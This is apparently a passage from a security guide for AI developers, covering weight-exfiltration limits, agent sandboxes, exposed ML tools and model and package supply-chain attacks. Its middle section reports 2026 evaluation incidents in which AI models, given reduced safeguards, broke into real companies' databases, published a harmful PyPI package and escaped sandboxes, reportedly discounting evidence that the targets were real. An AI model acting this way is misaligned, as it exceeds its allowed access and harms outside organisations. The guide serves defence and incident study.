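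These calculations assume a single outbound connection and a file of fixed size. If 100 machines each have their own limit of 10 megabits a second, together they can send a terabyte in 2 hours and 13 minutes, so the limit has to apply to their combined traffic. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which loses some quality but cuts the transfer time from 93 days to 23.

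*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced outbound limits on 22 May 2025 as part of its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's report on those protections lists "egress bandwidth controls" among the measures that guard model weights against non-state attackers. In the announcement, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before anyone noticed, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems".

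This was an aim, not a description of the limits in force that day. It depends on the intruder being unable to raise the limits, but they were in the network's settings rather than in hardware, so an intruder who took over those settings could remove them.

Bandwidth limits also protect very little apart from weights. At 1 megabit a second, a 256-bit encryption key takes less than a thousandth of a second to send, and a one-megabyte document explaining a new training method takes eight seconds. The patients' letters would take about an hour, so the medical company should focus on limiting connections to approved destinations instead.

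A patient thief may stay well below the limit. Copying the terabyte at a tenth of a 10-megabit allowance takes 93 days, and a security team that looks only for sudden peaks may never notice. Adding up outbound traffic over several weeks makes a slow leak easier to see. Network controls cannot stop an employee from carrying a terabyte out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

### Run agents' code in machines that can be thrown away

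Code from an AI agent is effectively untrusted because usually nobody has read it before it runs, but companies don't always treat it that way. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products. Most of the weaknesses found in the hosting were ordinary configuration errors.

The first product helped developers fix bugs. Its container could connect to an outside server and open cloud storage that held copies of the code repositories registered with the service. The second let users build their own agents. Its containers had no limits on outbound connections, contained leftover certificates and the addresses of internal services, and kept files between sessions, so one user could find another's files.

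One development team assumed that its cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. The other product had few restrictions because its developers expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Two products are too few to show how common these mistaken assumptions are, but both are easy to make. Four measures would have dealt with most of the problems Eykholt and colleagues found.

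The company can give each task a new virtual machine, started from an image that agents cannot change, and delete the machine and its disk when the task ends. Only named result files should leave the machine, in a format that cannot run code. Because agents sometimes need an hour to set up their software, teams can save a copy of the finished setup before work begins and reuse it for later tasks. This avoids the delay without keeping machines running between tasks or preserving anything the agent did during a task.

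Network rules should be enforced on the host machine or at a gateway, where code in the sandbox can't change them. SAP's rules failed because a customer's job could run under the one exempt user ID, whereas ROME's control of its own container did not affect the firewall outside it.

The sandbox should hold no standing credentials, meaning credentials that stay valid whether or not the current task needs them. A relay outside the sandbox can add a key to approved requests. For cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic now permits one outside connection by default, to the API of the model under test, and keeps the API keys out of the environment. Some model APIs can also search the web or run code, which would give a closed sandbox an indirect path to the internet, so the relay should refuse those features.

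Finally, the company should test before each run that the sandbox really is closed. The test has to take place in the sandbox that the agent will use, because a diagram or a settings file shows only what somebody intended:

1. A short script tries to contact a server that the company runs on the public internet, first by name, then by numeric address, then through any proxy or mirror the sandbox can use. It also tries the cloud metadata service. Every attempt should fail.
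2. The script contacts the one permitted service. This should succeed, because a sandbox whose network is simply broken would also pass the first step.
3. If either result is wrong, the software that launches runs refuses to start this one and alerts a person.

The test should repeat while the agent works, because some evaluation runs last longer than a day and an administrator may change a network setting during the run.

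A test like this finds a connection that somebody left open, but not an unknown software flaw like the one OpenAI's models used to escape in July 2026. Anthropic therefore also asks outside testers to let the model look for weaknesses. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally the exercise runs inside a second sandbox.

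### Evaluations that reached real companies in 2026

Several developers learned in 2026 that their supposedly closed sandboxes were open. The cases involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. Developers often switch off some safeguards for these exercises to measure what the model can do, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection for everyone outside the exercise.

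Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Among 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in or through environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for several leading developers. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but neither company knew that the machines were in fact connected.

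In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, a model published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. At first, Anthropic could contact only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic disclosed one more incident, which dated from January 2026. The model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. An exercise had been open to the internet in January, and nobody recognised the problem until July.

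The fault was easy to miss because so few runs went wrong and, for most evaluations, Anthropic had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews a random 1 per cent of 141,006 runs, six of which went wrong, the chance that the sample includes any of those six is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. But an open connection is present in every run of a misconfigured exercise, whether or not the model uses it, so a test of the sandbox would probably have found the fault on the first run.

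The prompts may have made the problem worse, because a model that believes it is offline has a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had discounted good evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It now asks testers to state which systems are in scope, and to instruct a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access.

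The other developers' cases were similar. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that models had used an unintended internet connection to enter a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, and OpenAI (2026) reported this six days later. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Its spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026) in *6th August 2026*, identified the model as Muse Spark and blamed the internet access on "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

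Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, again during an exercise where a fictional company shared its name with a real one. The model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google was the last developer to disclose, confirming the incidents on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's first announcement, although Irregular said it had told all the affected developers in late July. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that each developer disclosed separately, so the public learned only gradually that the cases had a common cause.

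### Developers and testing vendors share the responsibility

Irregular ran the environments and was best placed to close them off. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes the matching company name to a human oversight, saying its usual check had missed a little-known domain. It also describes the pressure of the work, with a developer typically wanting thousands of simulations on several models within 48 to 72 hours. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that the company fixed this the same day.

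The developers can't leave all of this to the vendor. They supplied models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic wrote prompts that described the network without checking whether the description was accurate. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that such evaluations typically had internet access, and that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side could assume that the other had secured the network.

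The published accounts still don't fully match. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. If Anthropic is right, the fault was probably in settings that several exercises shared, and repairing one exercise would not have been enough. Anthropic made similar errors itself. When it checked its own recent evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox, and it found no sandbox escapes.

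Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for any developer, because someone then checks the sandbox even if the vendor forgets. It does not settle who would pay for the damage. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) noted in August that questions of legal liability and disclosure were unanswered, and that Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem. In a letter to Meta that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

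A contract can settle much of this before a law does. It should cover at least these points:

- whether the environment should have internet access, and to which addresses
- who tests the sandbox before each run, with the result going to both sides
- who watches the run and has the power to stop it
- who informs outsiders if something goes wrong, and within how many hours

Matching domain names are easier to prevent. Internet standards reserve a few endings, including ".test", that nobody can register on the public internet, so a fictional company's address with one of these endings cannot match a real company's. A model may detect from the ending that the company is invented, which makes the exercise less realistic. The vendor can instead register an ordinary domain for the fictional company. Irregular proposes checking names again before each run, because people register new domains all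 the time, but somebody still has to find the match.

### When a test needs the internet

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, since real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate a model. This concern is reasonable, because a developer that underestimates a model may release it with too few safeguards. But many tests need only specific tools or documents, which staff can load into the sandbox beforehand.

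The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave agents internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that AISI told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the exercise. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it.

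AISI noticed its problem within three days, while the misconfigured exercises had gone unnoticed for months. That is still a long time for an agent to be acting against outsiders, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, with tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run and a reassessment of how AISI designs its tests.

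Anthropic has also resumed cyber evaluations by external evaluators, with no internet access by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs access, the company will first work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Until they can, it is better to test offline, even though this may underestimate the model's capabilities, because an online test could harm people who have not agreed to take part.

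## Set safe defaults in notebooks, clusters and storage

A sandbox or a firewall between zones is of little use if a stranger can open a researcher's notebook from the public internet and run code in it. This seldom takes a skilled attack. A researcher can expose the notebook just by running it with its default settings, perhaps after changing one so that a colleague can see a result. Defaults therefore matter a great deal in research teams, which often try new tools and don't always tell the security team.

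### Five settings to check first

Most accidental exposures of AI tools come from a few settings:

- The tool has no login, so anyone who can connect to it can use it.
- It listens on every network address. A server that listens only on the local address accepts connections from its own machine. One that listens on all addresses also accepts them from the office network and, if no firewall intervenes, from the internet.
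- Storage is public, so anyone who has or guesses a file's address can download the file.
- A container runs as administrator, which gives an intruder more ways to attack the machine beneath it.
- Debug pages stay on. They show developers error messages and settings, or give them a command line, and they are just as helpful to an intruder.

These settings are most dangerous when combined. In the 2025 attacks on Ray clusters, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw intruders start jobs through dashboards that had no login. When a job failed, the intruders read the error message on the same dashboard and corrected their commands.

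The defaults differ between tools and change between versions:

| Tool | As delivered | Safe setting | Visible sign of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter notebooks | Login on, local connections only | The same, with shared servers behind single sign-on | The notebook opens from outside the network without a login |
| Marimo notebooks | Login on for editing, but the terminal skipped it up to version 0.22.5 | Version 0.23.0 or later, terminal off | Connections to the terminal from unknown addresses |
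| Ray | No login before version 2.52, then optional; on for every cluster from 2.61 | Login on, dashboard open only to the local machine | A start-up warning that authentication is disabled |
| MLflow experiment tracker | Local connections only, no login | Behind single sign-on | The list of experiments appears without a login |
| Ollama model server | Local connections only, no login | The same, or a proxy with a login for shared use | Another machine can list the models |
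| ClickHouse database | Local connections only, with an empty password in a basic installation | A password for every account, internal addresses only | The database's port is open to the internet |
| Object storage | Private at the large cloud providers | Public access blocked for the whole account | A file opens in a browser that isn't logged in |

MLflow, which records the settings and results of training runs, often with the model files, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Hawkins's testers reached the model registry through a tracking server of this kind. Teams tend to start MLflow on one person's machine, where the lack of a login does little harm, and later move it to a shared server without adding one.

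### A notebook terminal that skipped the login

A notebook server runs whatever its user types, so a missing login check gives a stranger control of the whole server. Marimo, an open-source notebook tool, had this flaw, which its developers disclosed on 8 April 2026 (CVE-2026-39987, severity 9.3 out of 10). According to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), Marimo did not check the login on the connection to its terminal, a page for typing commands on the server, although it did on its other connections.

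The security company Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours. The first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure, although nobody had published ready-made attack code. In a later session, the attacker took a file of fake credentials in under three minutes. Another 125 IP addresses probed the decoys without using the flaw.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-407* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, states that the attack worked even with authentication enabled, and recommends keeping the terminal off unless someone asks for it. With that default, the missing check would have exposed only the people who used the terminal. Early reports also differed on which versions were vulnerable. Sysdig listed versions up to 0.20.4, whereas marimo's own notice covers everything up to 0.22.5, so a team that relied on the lower number could have left a vulnerable server running.

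According to OSV, an attacker could gain full administrator rights. Sysdig's decoys ran Marimo under an ordinary account, but the attacker still read the credentials because the notebook had access to them. Removing administrator rights protects the machine, but secrets stay exposed unless they are removed too.

Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, describes a second case in *AI agent at the wheel*, an intrusion on 10 May in which an AI agent apparently composed the later commands as it went. The intruder took two cloud credentials from an exposed Marimo notebook, used them to fetch a login key from a secrets store, and used that key to reach a server and copy an internal database. By Clark's timeline, about 69 minutes passed between the first connection and the last query. The intruder could fetch the key because the stolen credentials had permission to read it. A notebook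 template with a narrow, short-lived identity would have stopped the intruder at that step, even on an unpatched server.

### A safe default that people switch off

Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own hardware, shows the limits of safe defaults. By default, it accepts connections only from the local machine, but changing one setting opens it to everyone, according to OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*. People change the setting to use the model from another computer.

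The security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted 175,000 exposed Ollama servers over 293 days, and 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity, according to Arghire (2026), in *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. The number open at any one moment was therefore probably much lower. Some were also on home networks, so the total is a poor measure of exposure at companies. More worryingly, 48 per cent of the servers offered tool calling, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. Tool calling lets a model run code or contact other services, so a stranger could do more with those servers than generate text at someone else's expense.

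Attackers look for these servers. Decoys run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, most of them apparently reconnaissance, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026).

A tool's developers can make unsafe changes harder, for example by preventing the tool from listening on all network addresses until the user has set a password. A warning alone is easy to miss among start-up messages.

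### Open databases and public files

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz examined DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found a ClickHouse database that anyone could open and control without a password. It contained more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' chats and secret keys. Fortune (2025) also reported the exposure. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz contacted it, but Wiz did not report whether anyone else had found it first.

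The researchers had started with about 30 public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. They found the database only when they checked ports (the numbered entrances to a machine) other than the two that websites normally use. A company that scans only its websites would have missed it. One of the database's two addresses began with "dev". If that name was accurate, live customers' chats had reached a development system, which separating environments should prevent.

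Anthropic's accidental exposures in March 2026 also involved ordinary tools. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported on 26 March that anyone who knew how to request them could access close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog, including drafts about the model later released as Mythos Preview. The content management system (CMS) used to publish the blog made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure or customer data.

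The default setting determined how much harm the human error caused. Suppose staff forget to change the privacy setting once in every 1,000 uploads. If files are public by default, 3,000 uploads will expose about three files, and staff will probably never notice. If files are private by default and staff forget to publish them just as often, about three files will be missing from the website, and somebody will complain the same day.

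Five days later, Anthropic published the source code of its coding tool Claude Code by mistake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Someone had apparently uploaded the original code to NPM, a public registry for software packages, along with the finished version. Anthropic said the release contained no customer data or credentials and blamed human error in packaging. An outside researcher thought somebody had taken a shortcut past the normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the normal process allowed the mistake. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025. A safer release job checks the package against a list of approved files and stops if it contains any others.

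### The dispute over Ray's login

These exposures began with an oversight or a changed setting, but Ray's developers left out a login on purpose. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported the missing login, and the public catalogue of flaws listed it in November 2023. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives it a severity of 9.8 and marks it as disputed.

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, said it had fixed four other reported bugs but did not consider the missing login a vulnerability or a bug. It argued that because Ray exists to run submitted code, its security boundary lies outside the cluster, and users have to keep untrusted machines away. Anyscale also feared that a login would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect that boundary, but promised to add one later as an extra layer.

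The critics thought this left too much to users. SC Media's *New critical Ray AI framework vulnerability emerges* reported Bishop Fox's complaint that an administrator who turned on Ray's encrypted connections still could not give one colleague read-only access. Lumelsky and Elbaz believed that the assumption that users would secure their own clusters gave attackers their opportunity.

In March 2024, Lumelsky and Elbaz's company, Oligo, revealed the first campaign against exposed Ray servers, in which attackers stole secrets as well as computing power. According to VentureBeat, Anyscale had at first called Ray's behaviour "an expected behavior and a product feature". It then released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. Anyscale also pointed out that its paid, hosted version of Ray was unaffected because it had authentication enabled. That weakens the argument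 that a login does more harm than good.

Attacks continued despite the checking tool. In early November 2025, Oligo found a second campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. The intruders used Ray's own scheduling to run their program on every machine in a cluster. They distributed the program from the code-hosting site GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub.

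Exposure of Ray servers was widespread and probably grew, but the available counts don't establish exactly how many were open or how fast the number rose. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected servers on 28 March 2024, while Oligo was reporting thousands. Oligo's November 2025 article gives a figure of more than 230,000, but describes the growth both as tenfold and as a rise from a few thousand, which would be much steeper. In August 2026, a post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-62593* claimed over a million results for Ray dashboards on the search engine FOFA, but raw results may count one server many times.

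Ray's promised login arrived in version 2.52, released on 26 November 2025, two years after the promise. Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, presented it as a step towards making Ray secure by default and described it as "opt-out", but it was off until a user enabled it. On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck filed that default as a flaw, with a severity of 9.3. The catalogue withdrew the entry on 2 December because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the default fitted the vendor's own security model and the filing conflicted with the 2023 entry. The decision favoured Anyscale on a narrow point, since it measured Ray against Anyscale's stated assumptions, which many users were plainly not following.

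The strongest evidence against relying on isolation is a flaw that exposed developers' laptops. On 17 August 2026, the American cyber security agency CISA added another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of flaws that attackers are using. Paganini (2026) gives its severity as 9.4 in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. In versions before 2.52, a hostile web page could run commands on a developer's laptop if the developer was running Ray and opened the page in Firefox or Safari. This worked even if Ray was not open to the internet, because the browser was inside the boundary that users were supposed to build and could pass the page's requests to Ray. A similar weakness let a web page delete jobs in versions up to 2.53, because the commands for deleting them needed no login by default (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-2271*, 2026).

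Anyscale then changed its advice. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) recommends a login in development as well as production, and calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other". A hostile page cannot read or guess the login token, so the attack fails even if it reaches Ray. The login was still optional when Saglam wrote on 19 August 2026.

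Later versions of Ray turned on token authentication in two steps. In 2.59, according to Ray's documentation, starting a new local cluster from a Python script creates a token automatically, but a cluster started from the command line without a token still runs without authentication and logs a warning. From 2.61, Ray will not start any cluster without a token unless users turn authentication off on every machine in the cluster.

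The critics were right about the default, because too many users did not isolate their clusters and a login would have helped some of those who did. Anyscale was also right that a login can't replace isolation, and Marimo's terminal shows how a login can fail. Everyone on a Ray cluster shares the same token, which never expires and is sent unencrypted unless an administrator adds encryption. The token still can't give a colleague read-only access, as Bishop Fox wanted in 2023. It is harder to say whether an earlier login would have prevented the campaigns, because many owners run old versions and some would have switched it off, as Ollama's users do with its local setting.

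### Make the safe setting automatic

A company that uses these tools can't wait for the tools' developers to agree, and ETSI's standard does not require secure defaults, but the company can set its own.

The first step is to provide approved templates. A researcher who needs a notebook clicks a button and gets one behind single sign-on, on an internal address, under an ordinary account, with the terminal off and no fixed keys on disk. The template has to be quicker than a private installation, or researchers will avoid it. If half the company's notebooks did not start from the template, it needs improvement. Ray's guide explains that the software that manages Ray clusters on Kubernetes can generate a random token for each cluster and distribute it to the machines, if this is enabled in the configuration. Red Hat's AI platform, OpenShift AI 3.0, goes further and automatically applies network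 isolation, authentication and access control to every Ray cluster created there.

Templates and other settings should be stored as text files in a code repository, where a second person reviews each change and an automatic job applies it. The company can then see who opened a port and why, and can restore the earlier version. It can also search every file for a known bad setting. Saglam recommends searching for the setting that makes Ray's dashboard listen on all addresses, including in container images and cluster templates, and checking long-lived notebook environments for old versions. The method fails when engineers change settings by hand in the cloud provider's web console. The next automatic run may reverse an urgent repair or, if the job doesn't manage that setting, leave an unsafe change in place.

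Reviewers can also miss one unsafe line in 400, so some settings need a rule that rejects them. On Kubernetes, the control plane can check each request against such rules before it creates anything. A first set might reject containers that run as administrator, services with a public address but no approved login, and tool versions with serious known flaws. Cloud providers offer similar rules for a whole account, such as a block on public storage. Enforcing the rules immediately can stop legitimate research, so for the first two weeks they should only report violations while job owners fix the affected jobs. Cluster rules don't cover virtual machines started elsewhere, and they may not affect jobs that were already running when the rules took effect.

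Some exceptions are reasonable, such as a public address for a team that wants to show a model to a hospital for five days. The exception should name an owner, a reason and an end date, and the system should close the address automatically on that date. If the system only sends an email when the exception expires, the exception usually becomes permanent. A team that renews the exception a third time probably needs a properly secured demonstration server.

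Settings still drift gradually from what the company approved, so one scan should compare the running settings with the approved ones from inside the company's systems. Another should check from the internet every port on every address the company owns, since DeepSeek's database was on ports that a check of its websites would have missed. Daily scans can be too infrequent. If a flaw becomes public at a random moment, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the next daily scan is more than 9 hours and 41 minutes away, which is how long Marimo's first attacker took. Checking the most exposed tools every hour takes comparatively little work. That check should look for the tools themselves as well as known flaws, because Marimo's flaw had no catalogue number when the first attack came, and a scanner that searched by number would have missed it.

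The 30-employee company that summarises patients' letters doesn't need all of this, and it can leave cluster rules until it has a cluster. It can block public storage for its whole cloud account in an afternoon, keep one notebook template, and pay for a daily external scan.

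## Check packages, models and datasets before they run

AI teams load a lot of other people's work into their notebooks, mostly Python packages, models and datasets. Any of these can contain code, which then runs inside the environment with the user's own access. This can happen even if the notebook requires a login, has an internal address and runs without administrator rights.

### How opening a file can run code

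Most of the instructions for rebuilding objects in a pickle file are harmless, such as creating a list or adding a number to it. But Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the format lets a file specify a function from any installed library and its inputs. If that function runs operating-system commands, Python will run it while loading the file.

Other models come with a separate program, because a new design often needs Python code that the user's software doesn't have yet. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download that code from the model's page and run it if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. Some datasets also come with a script that fetches and arranges the records. The page's owner can change the code later, so a safe model may become unsafe.

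Configuration files can carry code even though they are plain text. A chat model's files usually include a template that puts the user's messages into the layout the model learned in training. Many templates are written in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions. If software fills in a template without restricting it, the template may be able to call ordinary Python functions. Dataset settings can have similar weaknesses, and the intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 first ran code there through a malicious dataset.

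### Four remedies and what each one misses

| Remedy | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data-only format, such as safetensors | Code inside the weights file | Scripts and settings that come with the weights, and flaws in the loading software |
| Scanning | Known malware and calls to suspicious functions | New tricks, and anything the code downloads later |
| Blocking remote code | Python files on the model's page | Pickle files, and flaws that bypass the setting |
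| Loading in a sandbox | Damage outside the sandbox | Code that stays quiet until someone runs it elsewhere |

A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest is the numbers, so the file contains no code for the loader to run. The format works well for finished weights. Training checkpoints may also store Python objects, such as the state of the training program, and many teams keep using pickle for those. Pickle is acceptable there if only the team can write to the storage.

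Some older models exist only as pickle files. Converting one to safetensors means loading it, which runs any code inside, so the conversion should happen on a disposable machine with no network access or credentials. Everyone can then use the converted copy.

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and checks the functions they name against a list. A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function its developers didn't think of. A list of permitted functions is stricter but rejects some harmless models, which a person then has to review. The permitted list is still the better choice for outside models, because loading weights requires only a few functions.

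A sandbox protects the most because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile code. But some malware behaves differently when it detects a virtual machine, so a test that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a file is safe. Teams should keep running third-party models in a sandbox even after the models pass a test.

### A Transformers flaw that bypassed the safety setting

Blocking remote code is the easiest of these remedies, since Transformers leaves `trust_remote_code` off by default. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how a model could run untrusted code even with that setting off, through a flaw listed as CVE-2026-4372.

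Hugging Face's Transformers library copied the entries in a model's configuration file into its own settings without checking whether an outsider should be able to change them. One internal setting chose the code for attention, a central calculation in language models. If its value was the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded the code from that repository and ran it with the user's full rights. The developers had apparently seen part of the danger, because the library removed this setting when it saved a configuration file, but it did not do so when it loaded one.

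The flaw was present for 187 days, from 29 August 2025 to 4 March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, narrows this to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with the optional kernels package.

That condition greatly reduces the scale. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during the period, but only about 1.7 million of the kernels package, which is less than 1 per cent as many. It argues that kernels is common on GPU systems, where the most valuable credentials are. That is a fair point, although Pluto Security reports no actual victims or thefts.

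Hugging Face released a fix within 10 days of the first report. It blocks two dangerous settings by name and requires `trust_remote_code` for attention code from outside an official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted settings, because nobody can foresee every dangerous one. The release notes listed the fix as one item among routine changes, and the public catalogue entry came 81 days later. By then, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads.

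PyTorch's restricted loader had failed in a similar way in April 2025, and researchers found another flaw in it in January 2026. Pluto Security concludes that developers should treat loading any model as running code, whatever the settings. That seems right, given three failures in two major libraries. The most reliable control here was to load models on a machine with no credentials and no outbound connections. The Transformers attack had to download its code, so it would have failed on such a machine even before anyone knew about the flaw.

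### The fake OpenAI repository

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI page on Hugging Face, found on 7 May, that copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the files and run a script. A safer file format would not have helped people who ran that script.

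The script displayed fake training output. Then a function named as if it checked the files' integrity fetched a command from a public website and ran it. On Windows, the command installed a program that took screenshots and collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and saved logins for remote servers. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without an error message.

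The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, before the site removed it. Its counter showed about 244,000 downloads. Pluto Security cites that number as evidence of how far a crude attack can spread, but HiddenLayer considers it almost certainly inflated, and nobody knows how many people ran the script. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, so a page's popularity doesn't prove that it is genuine.

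HiddenLayer also found six pages under another account that had carried a nearly identical script since 24 April. The two scripts had different hashes, so a scanner looking for an exact copy of one would have missed the other. Both fetched their command from the same web address, and the attackers could change that command without touching the pages. Pinning a download, which means always fetching one exact version, would therefore not have stopped the attackers from changing what the script did.

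The simplest control is to confirm the publisher before anyone downloads a model. A reviewer who started from OpenAI's announcement would probably have reached the real page instead of one from an account called Open-OSS. A sandbox with no outbound connections would also have stopped the attack, because the script had to download everything harmful.

### A security scanner that exposed LiteLLM's publishing keys

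Packages are code, so a data-only format can't make them safe. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use models from many companies through one interface. They did this without changing LiteLLM's main source code.

LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that searches software for known flaws. Attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM's build pipeline did not pin Trivy to a version, and it ran every step in one shared environment that held long-lived publishing keys. The infected scanner could read those keys, and the attackers used them to upload their own releases to PyPI.

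The entry point is not entirely settled. According to the security company ReversingLabs, as reported by SANS Internet Storm Center, the attackers got in through Dholakia's personal GitHub account. The explanations may overlap, since LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) links the Trivy theft to the possible takeover of a maintainer's PyPI account.

The maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI runs the registry, so it is better placed to know. It counted more than 119,000 downloads and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Automated systems may download a package many times, so the download figure is not a count of victims. But automation also makes a short exposure dangerous. If a company started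 200 evenly spaced jobs a day, each installing the newest version, about 21 would have started in those 152 minutes.

The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to remote machines, and requested more credentials from the cloud metadata service. On Kubernetes, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and install itself on every machine. FutureSearch (2026) explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* how it came to report the malware first. One of its engineers had a plugin in the Cursor code editor that depended on LiteLLM, so the malicious version was installed without anyone requesting it. The malware might have gone unnoticed for longer, but a bug made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed.

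The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image because that image pins its packages. LiteLLM could have stopped the attack, even with an infected scanner, by running the scanner in an environment with no publishing keys.

### PyTorch Lightning and an upload from outside the pipeline

On 30 April, attackers published two malicious versions of Lightning, the main package of a popular framework for training PyTorch models. The malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the package. Prabhu (2026) reported the same day, in *lightning*, that it stole tokens, environment variables and cloud secrets.

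The malware was also built to spread. It used stolen GitHub tokens to write itself into up to 50 branches, or parallel versions, of each repository the tokens let it change, according to The Hacker News (2026). It made those changes under a false identity imitating Anthropic's Claude Code, which a busy reviewer might take for routine work by an agent. It also altered packages on the developer's machine, so that the developer might publish them for others to install. SecurityWeek's *1,800 Hit in Mini Shai-Hulud Attack on SAP, Lightning, Intercom* counts over 1,800 affected developers, a figure that covers the whole campaign and not just Lightning.

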